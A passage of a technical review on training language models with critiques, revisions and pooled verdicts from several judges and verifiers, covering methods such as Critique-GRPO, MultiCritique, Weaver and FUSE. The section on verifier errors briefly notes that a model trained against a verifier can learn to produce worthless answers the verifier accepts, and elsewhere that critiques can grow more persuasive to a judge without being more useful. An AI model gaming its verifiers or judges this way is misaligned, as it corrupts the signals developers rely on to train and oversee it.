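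Unlike InfiFPO, on-policy distillation has the target write all the answers and the teacher score them without an external label. The teacher can therefore push the target away from any token, whereas InfiFPO's sources can't override the reward model. But no reward model or program checks the teacher, so the target will copy its mistakes. Developers can add such a check. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, MiMo-V2-Flash can combine the teachers' token-level signals with rewards for the final outcome, which makes it even more similar to FuseRLHF.

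Choosing the right teacher is also easier in these systems, because the developers know which teacher specialises in which subject. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the subject of the prompt determines which teacher evaluates the answer. Even so, some of the Super model's benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so no single stopping point suited every skill.

These projects are not evidence for or against InfiFPO, which is meant for sources from different families. Their teachers are specialised versions or earlier checkpoints of the developer's own model, so the developer has full access to them and their vocabularies match the target's. The InfiFPO experiments did not compare it with on-policy distillation, even for the Qwen targets, which came from the same family as three of the sources.

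## Critiques and corrections as training data

The methods so far reduce the judgement of an answer to a label, a score or a probability. A critique can also locate an error, explain why it is wrong and suggest a fix.

In an invented problem, pens cost $3 each and a shop takes 20% off an order of 15. A model writes, "15 × 3 = 45. 20% of 45 is 9. 45 + 9 = 54, so the order costs $54." The table shows four forms of feedback on this answer.

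| Form | What the source model supplies |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | A label marking another answer, which ends in $36, as better |
| Score | 0.2 out of 1 |
| Critique | "The first two steps are right. The third adds the discount, but a discount lowers the price. Subtract 9 from 45." |
| Correction | "15 × 3 = 45. 20% of 45 is 9. 45 − 9 = 36, so the order costs $36." |

The preference label would be the same if the judge had only disliked the layout. The correction contains the right working but not the reason for the change.

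*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, analysed a dataset in which human annotators gave preferences, scores and written comments on the same pairs of answers. One annotator's preference held most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the comments added little. But the comments helped predict how strongly the annotator preferred the answer. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better therefore gains little by paying for critiques, unless the training method can use the explanations.

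### Four ways to train on a critique

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the original answer, $c$ for the critique and $y'$ for the revised answer.

| Method | One training example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing critiques | Prompt and original answer as input, critique as output | $-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)$ |
| Imitating revisions | Prompt as input, revised answer as output | $-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ |
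| Revision pairs | Prompt, with the revised answer preferred to the original | DPO loss with $y_w=y'$ and $y_l=y$ |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompt, with the target's answers, critiques and usually revisions | Depends on the method (see below) |

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques, then tested how well they solved ordinary problems without writing any. The training data were 50,000 questions and error-prone answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote the critiques. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

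| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers that GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Length does not explain the result, although critiques are usually longer than answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2 when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. It reached 52.0 with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A critique of a wrong solution may well include the correct working, so the target model could be learning some of GPT-4o's mathematics as well as its judgement.

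A later comparison found a much smaller benefit. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 training questions and averaged scores across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Critique fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.0 to 34.8, while imitating expert solutions raised it to 33.0. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 54.2 after critique fine-tuning and 56.3 after imitating expert solutions. The smaller dataset may partly explain the smaller benefit.

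To train a target model to imitate revisions, a developer shows a model the original answer and the critique, collects its revised answer, and usually keeps only revisions that pass a check. The target model then trains on only the prompt and the revised answer, so it learns to write the better answer on the first attempt. In the same comparison, this method scored 35.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 59.5 with Qwen3-8B, better than critique fine-tuning with both models.

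Revision pairs also use the original answer, as an example of what to avoid. They have a useful mathematical property when the revision leaves the start of the answer alone. If $y$ and $y'$ share their first $k$ tokens, the probabilities of those tokens cancel:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t>k}\log\pi_\theta(y'_t\mid x,y'_{<t})-\sum_{t>k}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

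The same happens for the reference model. In the pen example, the two solutions are identical through the third "45", so the DPO loss depends only on the plus or minus sign that follows and the text after it. The pair leaves out the critique's explanation but still shows where the error is. If the revision rewrites the whole answer, the pair no longer shows the location either.

It matters whether a source model or the target writes the revision. If a source rewrites the target's answers, every preferred answer comes from the source and every dispreferred one from the target, as in the mixed pairs that failed in WRPO's preliminary test. If the target revises its own answers using a source's critiques, it writes both answers in each pair, and the source supplies only the judgement.

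### Critiques during reinforcement learning

Critique-GRPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the target writes several answers to each question. Each answer receives a reward, here 1 if correct and 0 if not, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the target learns nothing from the question. Zhang and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions.

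When all the answers to a question fail, Critique-GRPO obtains a critique of each one, has the target revise them, and adds some of the revisions to the group. Suppose four answers fail and one revision succeeds. The average reward is then 0.2, so the revision has an advantage of 0.8 and each failed answer −0.2. The original answers keep the usual GRPO loss. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, the loss for a revision with advantage $A'$ is

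$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rev}}=-A'\sum_t\frac{p_t}{p_t+\gamma},\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y'_t\mid x,y'_{<t}).$$

The critique does not appear in $p_t$, because the target has to learn to write the revision without it. The fraction gives more weight in training to tokens to which the target assigns low probability. With $\gamma=0.1$, the gradient with respect to log-probability is 2.8 times as large for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.9.

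| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Rewards only, better of two methods | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Rewards, and a statement that the answer is wrong | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Rewards, and the same statement with the right final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Rewards, and a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Critiques that only declared the answer wrong produced over 40% of the gain over rewards alone. The detail in the step-by-step critiques added another 2.5 and 2.2 points. Without the extra weight on unlikely tokens, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 44.0 with step-by-step critiques, so how the target model learned from the revisions mattered at least as much as having them.

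A stronger critic made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1 with GPT-4o as critic, 46.8 with Llama-3.1-405B and 48.0 with a specialised 7-billion-parameter critic. Qwen3-8B scored 68.1 when it critiqued its own answers. At least in mathematics, much of the benefit may come from making the target model try again, which does not need a second model.

Other recent methods leave out the revision. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the target writes an answer, receives written feedback, and then acts as its own teacher. A copy of the target with the feedback in its prompt reassesses every token of the original answer, and the target learns to match that copy without seeing the feedback:

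$$\mathcal L=\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\mathrm{copy}}(\cdot\mid x,y,c,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. This resembles on-policy distillation, except that the teacher knows more only because it has read the feedback. In the pen example, the critique might lower the probability of the plus sign from 0.6 to 0.05 and barely affect the correct steps before it. When *MulFeRL* (2026) tested this method as a baseline, GPT-4o wrote the feedback, so GPT-4o's judgement reached individual tokens without the target imitating any of its text.

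*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the target to make its first attempts more like the second attempts it writes after reading feedback.

Self-distillation works only if the target can use feedback in its prompt. The method's developers found that its gains grew with model size and that it could do worse than GRPO on weaker models. They also warn that a model may learn nothing from misleading feedback. Even accurate feedback may not help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried the method with a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. The model solved 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. Results varied widely between the three runs, but the model did worse with feedback in all three. The researchers suggest that the task's detailed numerical rewards made the written feedback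 redundant.

### Merging critiques from several models

Critiques such as "step 3 adds the discount" and "step 2 gets the percentage wrong" can't be averaged the way scores of 0.6 and 0.8 can. Counting votes on each claim is risky, because a real fault that only one critic noticed gets the same vote count as a fault that one critic invented. Another model has to read the claims and decide which are true.

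Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, call their version MultiCritique. It covers about 32,000 answers to 10,700 prompts and works as follows:

1. GPT-4 describes the task, writes criteria for a good answer and, except in mathematics and coding, writes a reference answer.
2. Four critics (GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B) critique the answer separately. Each critique is a list of single claims, and each claim gives a fault's location, description, suggested fix, criterion and severity.
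3. GPT-4 reads all four lists and puts every claim into one of seven quality categories.
4. GPT-4 merges the accurate claims, including duplicates, corrects or drops the flawed ones, and writes a final critique.

Suppose two critics of the pen answer point out the wrong sign in different words, a third claims that 20% of 45 is 8, and the fourth finds nothing wrong. GPT-4 should merge the two correct claims and drop the false one. If it keeps the false one, the final critique will include an instruction to make a correct step wrong. The researchers did not let the critics debate, because in early tests the models were easily influenced by one another's critiques. But GPT-4 reads all the critiques before judging them, so it could be influenced too. GPT-4 also takes part in every step, so when another critic finds a fault that GPT-4 tends to overlook, that finding must still pass GPT-4's check.

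Lan and colleagues tested whether merging helps by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write critiques, using either the merged critiques or those of one critic. GPT-4 rated the trained model's critiques at 5.17 out of 10 with merged data and 5.07 with GPT-4's critiques alone. When other models used the critiques to revise mathematics and coding answers, 20.9% of the revisions passed with merged data and 18.4% with GPT-4's alone. These gains are small given that merging used three extra critics. Some of the improvement could also come from GPT-4 checking the claims a second time. A fair control would have GPT-4 check and rewrite its own critiques, but the paper does not report one.

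The project then trained the same model by reinforcement learning on pairs of critiques, in which GPT-4 had picked the one with fewer or milder flaws. Because GPT-4 could be wrong, four small models each wrote eight revisions based on each critique. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average, as scored by a reward model or, in mathematics, checked against the correct answer. Training on the filtered pairs raised the rating of the model's critiques from 5.71 to 6.07, while training on the unfiltered pairs lowered it to 4.84.

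The dataset cost about $9,300, or 29 cents per critique, compared with an estimated $8 for a human-written one. Lan and colleagues used it to train a critic, so their results do not show whether merged critiques also improve a target model's answers.

### Choosing the feedback by uncertainty

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, asked which type of feedback suits which prompt. They trained one model, Vicuna-7B, on several types of feedback from a single source, GPT-3.5-turbo. The 30,000 prompts covered question answering, dialogue and summarisation.

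The target model answered every prompt, and the researchers sorted the prompts into thirds by perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the target assigned to its own answer. For the third with the lowest perplexity, GPT-3.5 suggested improvements and the target revised its answer. For the middle third, GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer itself. For the highest third, GPT-3.5 picked the better of two answers by the target. Each case produced a preference pair, with any revised answer counted as preferred.

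The rule came from a pilot study of 500 prompts that estimated each pair's information gain. Let $p$ be the probability that the target favours the better answer, considering only these two, and $p^*$ the same probability for the ideal model in the DPO derivation. The gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}=H(p)-H(p^*),\qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta R/\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice and 0 for a certain one. A pair scores well if the target is undecided between the answers and the ideal model is confident. Critiques worked slightly better than the other feedback on low-perplexity prompts, rewritten answers worked best on medium-perplexity prompts, and preferences worked best on high-perplexity prompts. One plausible reason is that the target can act on advice about things it nearly knows but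 needs a stronger model's text for harder material. On the most uncertain prompts, its own answers may differ enough for a comparison to be informative.

However, the formula counts some of the most useful feedback as harmful. If $p$ is 0.5 and $\Delta R/\beta$ is 2, then $p^*$ is 0.88 and the gain is 0.47 bits. If $p$ is 0.12, the same reward difference gives a $p^*$ of 0.5 and a gain of −0.47 bits, even though the pair has corrected a mistaken preference.

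The table shows the results after DPO. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5, and the reward model's scores have no fixed scale.

| Feedback | GPT-4 rating | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 0.46 |
| Critiques only | 3.68 | 0.69 |
| Rewritten answers only | 3.60 | 0.69 |
| Preferences only | 3.78 | 0.80 |
| One type per prompt, at random | 3.69 | 0.72 |
| All three types for every prompt | 3.59 | 0.67 |
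| One type per prompt, by perplexity | 4.16 | 1.01 |

The reward model's scores are weak evidence here, because the researchers also used that model to estimate information gain. But six researchers also favored the mixed method when they compared it with preferences alone on 300 test prompts. They chose the mixed method 51% of the time and preferences alone 19% of the time. When the target trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the figures were 34% and 18%, and the rest were ties.

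The dataset that gave every prompt all three types of feedback contained every type of pair the winning recipe used, so it is harder to explain why it did worse than preferences alone. Sorting by perplexity may also have worked partly by separating the tasks, since summaries tended to have the highest perplexity and preferences suited them best. When the researchers sorted prompts into thirds within each task, the reward-model score for summaries fell from 1.19 to 0.74. But assigning one type of feedback to each task averaged 0.87, which was also worse than sorting all prompts together, so task alone does not explain the advantage.

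### How critiques go wrong

Published error rates for critiques used in training are high. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, including correct steps marked wrong, missed errors and vague explanations. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues report that only 60% of step-by-step critiques were valid on unusually hard questions, which the model being trained had failed four times. Both papers were published in 2025, and newer critics may do better.

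When a critique invents a fault, the damage depends on the method. A target trained to write critiques learns to invent faults too. If the target instead revises its answers, it may replace a correct step with a wrong one. In mathematics, a program can catch this by checking the final answer. Yu and colleagues had no such check and always labelled the revision as preferred, so an invented fault could produce a pair with the wrong label and train the target towards the worse answer.

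GPT-4o probably missed many faults in the WebInstruct data. Wang, Yue and Chen estimate that more than 50% of the original answers are wrong, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of them correct, so it approved some wrong answers unless their estimate is too high. In the version of Critique-GRPO that uses step-by-step critiques, the critic's verdict also sets the reward, so a faulty answer gets the full reward if the critic misses the fault.

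A correct critique may still fail to produce a better answer. On the same hard questions, critiques that only marked the target's answer as wrong were always accurate, but just 2% of the revisions succeeded. Adding the correct final answer did not help. With step-by-step critiques, 36% succeeded, even though many of those critiques were invalid. In MultiCritique, removing the evaluation criteria from the training data lowered GPT-4's rating of the critiques from 5.71 to 5.46 but raised its rating of the resulting revisions from 5.78 to 6.17.

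Critiques can also become more convincing to a judge without becoming more useful. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4's rating of the MultiCritique model's critiques rose from 4.64 to 5.70 on mathematics problems solved in words, and from 5.21 to 6.21 on those solved with code, but the share of mathematics and coding revisions that passed stayed at about 19.3%. Lan and colleagues attribute this to instability in how the benchmark measures revisions. The result is also consistent with the model having learned to write critiques that GPT-4 rates highly.

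## Combining the verdicts of several judges and verifiers

A developer can directly count or average scores, votes and pass/fail labels, but not written critiques. Developers combine these verdicts in the hope that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends on how often each judge is wrong and how often the judges are wrong on the same cases.

### Types of verifier and their errors

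| Type | How it reaches a verdict | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match checker | A program compares the final answer with a known solution | Rejects "180 minutes" when the solution says "3 hours" |
| Test suite | A computer runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs | Accepts code that fails on an input missing from the tests, or rejects correct code over a detail the task never specified |
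| Proof checker | Software such as Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that mistranslates the original question |
| Model-based verifier | A model decides whether an answer is correct, with or without a known solution | Accepts a wrong answer that looks right |
| Judge | A language model scores or compares answers for general quality | Favours length, confidence or a familiar style |

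A verifier's true-positive rate $t$ is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. A developer building training data cares more about precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and this also depends on how often the generator is right. If a fraction $p$ of its answers are correct, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

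Suppose a verifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 checks 1,000 answers. If the generator is right 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 180 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones, so about 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 correct answers and 98 incorrect ones, and precision falls to about 16%, even though the verifier's error rates are the same. Positive labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest prompts, where a target has the most to learn from its sources.

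A second verifier could raise precision a great deal if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and the developer keeps only answers that both accept. When 2% of answers are correct, about 16 correct and 10 incorrect answers remain, so precision rises from 16% to 62%. If the second verifier always repeats the first one's verdict, precision stays at 16%.

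### Measured error rates

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of verifiers on four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. Three widely used rule-based verifiers, which extend exact matching with hand-written rules for equivalent expressions, had a precision above 99%, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. On a general-science dataset, one of them accepted just 47%. The verifiers also missed more correct answers when the answers came from a stronger model.

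Test suites can have the same fault. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audited problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found flaws in at least 16% of it.

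When a verifier rejects correct answers, a developer loses training data and may label a good answer as dispreferred. One remedy is to have a model recheck the rejected answers. About 17% of the answers that the rule-based verifier had rejected were correct, judging by the precision of a coin-flip baseline. A general 7-billion-parameter reasoning model found 59% of these correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. The best specialised verifier scored 86% and 90% on the same two measures. Combining the rules with a model in this way raised the overall true-positive rate by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when the training answers are hard to check.

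A verifier's false-positive rate also depends on which model writes the answers. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted about 30% of these answers, and even the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 19%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%, and xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning, accepted 0.2%. Few models write such answers by accident, but a target model trained against the verifier can learn to.

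### Votes, averages and minimums

Suppose three judges score two answers to the same prompt. These scores are invented.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Answer Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under majority vote, each judge picks the answer it scored higher, and P wins by two to one. Q has the higher mean score and the higher minimum score. If the developer knew that judge 3 was barely better than chance and used weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, P would win again, by 0.64 to 0.60. From the same scores, majority vote and the weighted mean would therefore train the target towards P, while the plain mean and the minimum would train it towards Q.

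Majority vote ignores the size of each judge's score, which makes it robust to a judge with an unusual scale. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The mean uses more information, but only makes sense if the scores are comparable. A reward model whose scores range from −20 to 20 will dominate the average when combined with a judge that scores from 0 to 1, so developers usually rescale the scores first.

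Taking the minimum score gives every judge a veto. This protects against an answer that one judge scores too high, since the others can still score it low, but adding judges also leads to more mistaken vetoes. If independent accept/reject verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers, three would all accept 73% of them and five only 59%.

### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Weighting requires some idea of how accurate each judge is. A developer with plenty of correct labels can measure this directly, but then hardly needs the judges. Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that estimates accuracy from the judges' verdicts alone:

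1. Guess which answers are correct, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each judge's true-positive rate $t_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. It starts from the overall odds of a correct answer and adds evidence from each verdict:

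$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\sum_{i\ \text{accepts}}\log\frac{t_i}{f_i}+\sum_{i\ \text{rejects}}\log\frac{1-t_i}{1-f_i}.$$

Suppose judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, while B and C each accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. If A accepts an answer and the other two reject it, majority vote rejects it. If half of all answers are correct, the formula gives this one an 81% chance of being correct, because B's and C's verdicts carry little information. If only 2% of all answers are correct, the chance is 8%.

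The calculations are valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose B and C are nearly the same model and always agree, and both are right 70% of the time. A is right 80% of the time, independently of them. The majority vote in step 1 is then always B's verdict. Step 2 estimates the accuracy of B and C at 100% and that of A at 62%, the rate at which A agrees with them. Step 3 assigns B's verdicts a probability of 1, so the method's final labels are right 70% of the time, less often than A's verdicts alone.

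### Weaver and FUSE

Two recent projects adapt this idea to language models. Both use a relation between accuracy and agreement. Let $S_i$ be 1 if verifier $i$ accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and let $a_i=t_i-f_i$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. If two verifiers err independently given the truth, the covariance of their verdicts is

$$C_{ij}=p(1-p)\,a_i a_j.$$

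With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, so

$$a_1^2=\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{p(1-p)\,C_{23}}.$$

For example, if half of all answers are correct and the covariances are $C_{12}=0.12$, $C_{13}=0.08$ and $C_{23}=0.06$, then $a_1$ is 0.8. The sign of $a_1$ is ambiguous because a panel that was always wrong would agree as much as one that was always right, so we have to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

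*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which converts every verifier's score to accept or reject, drops the verifiers that seem uninformative, and finds the verifier accuracies that best reproduce the agreement between all pairs. True labels for 1% of the questions are enough to estimate $p$. The researchers had tried learning the weights directly from labels, which beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points when every answer was labeled. But with labels for only 1%, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

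*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no true labels. It also begins by testing the independence assumption. If any three verifiers $i$, $j$ and $k$ err independently, the three-way covariance of their verdicts is $p(1-p)(1-2p)\,a_i a_j a_k$. Dividing this by $C_{ij}$ leaves $(1-2p)\,a_k$, which is the same for every pair $i$ and $j$. If the ratio varies between pairs, some errors are dependent. *FUSE* adjusts the score at which each verifier counts as accepting until the ratios are as equal as possible, then estimates the accuracies. It uses them to calculate each answer's probability of being correct from every group of three verifiers, averages the results, and fits weights for the original scores to match these averages.

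Equal ratios do not prove that the estimates are right, because the hidden yes-or-no property that the method uses to explain the verifiers' agreement may not be correctness. If every verifier responds to a confident tone and errs independently in detecting it, the ratios will be equal, but FUSE will have measured how well each verifier detects that tone.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on Weaver's data, in which a Llama model wrote 100 answers to each question and up to 33 open models scored them. The task was to pick one correct answer. The table gives average percentages over five benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

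| How the answer was chosen | True labels used | Llama 70B answers | Llama 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 63.1 | 43.4 |
| Most common final answer, no verifier | None | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | None | 69.5 | 49.1 |
| Best single verifier | All | 74.2 | 63.1 |
| Mean of the verifiers' scores | None | 77.9 | 60.1 |
| Weaver | 5% | 81.8 | 64.3 |
| FUSE | None | 81.9 | 64.4 |
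| Weights from logistic regression | 5% | 82.7 | 60.8 |
| Perfect verifier | All | 88.6 | 96.9 |

Taking the plain mean gives most of the improvement over a random choice. Weaver and FUSE score about 4 points higher than the mean in both columns. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the mean on all five benchmarks with both generators, by 9.7 points on average. This would be expected if many of the verifiers share errors, and Lee and colleagues did find large correlations among the reward models even after accounting for which answers were correct. The last row shows that the smaller Llama model almost always wrote at least one correct answer in 100, but the best methods picked a correct one for less than two thirds of the questions.

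FUSE beat the mean on one of two harder tests and matched it on the other. On 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the mean of seven verifiers (51.4%) was slightly worse than a random choice (52.1%), and FUSE reached 54.3%. FUSE's gain over chance amounts to about 14 questions. Simple averaging works well when judges are about equally good and err independently. Nine verifiers came close to this on 123 problems based on the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, where their mean scored 63.8%, compared with 59.7% for the best single verifier, and FUSE only matched the mean.

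Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver averaged 87.7% on four benchmarks, slightly above the 86.7% of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. When Lee and colleagues reran the published code, they found typing errors in the paper's results. Weaver's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 64.1% rather than 72.1%. Correcting this lowers Weaver's average to 85.7%, below o3-mini's.

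Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined probability. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less compute for verification. Total compute per question, apparently including the compute used to write the 100 answers, fell by 97%. The small verifier was trained on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so it may do worse on unfamiliar subjects. Still, a developer could use a model like this to label a large training set with the pooled judgement of many verifiers, without much compute. Neither project tried that; both used verifiers to pick answers at run time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list better labels for preference training as future work.

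### What averaging does to shared errors

Zhong and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that combining several sources in FuseRL reduces the variance of their biases. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the bias that source model $i$ introduces for some prompt, and let the weights $w_i$ sum to one. The proof assumes that the biases are independent and come from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted bias then satisfies

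$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\epsilon_i\Big]=\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i\epsilon_i\Big)=\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The variance is smaller than $\sigma^2$ whenever more than one source has nonzero weight, and with four equal weights it is $\sigma^2/4$. But averaging does not reduce the mean bias $\mu$, even under these generous assumptions, so if every source tends to be overconfident, their average will be just as overconfident.

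Independence is the weaker assumption in practice. If each pair of biases has correlation $\rho$, the variance also includes a term $2\rho\sigma^2 w_i w_j$ for every pair, and the total becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2\Big).$$

With four equal weights and a correlation of 0.6, the average has 70% of the variance of a single source. Adding more sources never brings this below 60%. The same formula applies to judges, with $\epsilon_i$ as the error in judge $i$'s score.

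The proof also treats the weights as fixed. In FuseRL they depend on ArmoRM's scores, which a source's style can affect. Suppose two sources are equally good, and each one's style independently raises or lowers its score by 0.05 with equal chance, so that the mean bias is zero. At FuseRL's temperature of 0.005, the source whose style raised its score takes nearly all the weight whenever the two differ. The weighted bias is then +0.05 for three prompts in four and −0.05 for the fourth, with a mean of +0.025. Weighting by score has created a bias that neither source had on average. Concentrating the weight on one source also leaves little reduction in variance.

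The proposition concerns only the models that write the answers. Reducing ArmoRM's own errors would require several judges, and the benefit would depend on how correlated the judges' errors are.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

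Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people answering independently would also tend to pick those. Mistakes in the answer key would raise the agreement too, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. It is harder to explain in these ways why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that stronger models make more similar errors, using a measure that takes into account the probabilities they assign to each option. A developer who assembles a panel from the best available models may therefore be choosing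 the ones with the most similar errors.

Studies from 2026 measured the dependence between judges directly. They express it as an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

This is the variance formula for equal weights, turned upside down.

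| | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Limit with endless judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judges, drawn from seven model families and including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9% of those, although unanimous independent judges would almost never be wrong.

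Part of the correlation must come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. If 55 of 100 people chose one label, a judge that chose the other hasn't clearly made a mistake. But sorting the pairs by how much people disagreed accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. The panel was also worth only about two independent judges on RewardBench, whose preference pairs are closer to the labelling that feedback fusion needs.

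Kohli also reports that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three language datasets, by as much as 6.5 points. But a developer would have to know in advance which judge was best, and it was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. On the main dataset, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, so a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad judge, even when it doesn't improve on a good one. Using Dawid and Skene's method or weighting judges by accuracy to combine the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights.

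Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found weaker correlation among their ten judges. Even so, in up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, a difference that was significant when they treated the judges as independent was no longer significant after they accounted for shared errors. The best voting method depended on whether most of the judges shared an error or only a smaller group did.

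Different kinds of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge from two other vendors. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training, over-literal reading, and human raters following unwritten conventions, but its data cannot separate them.

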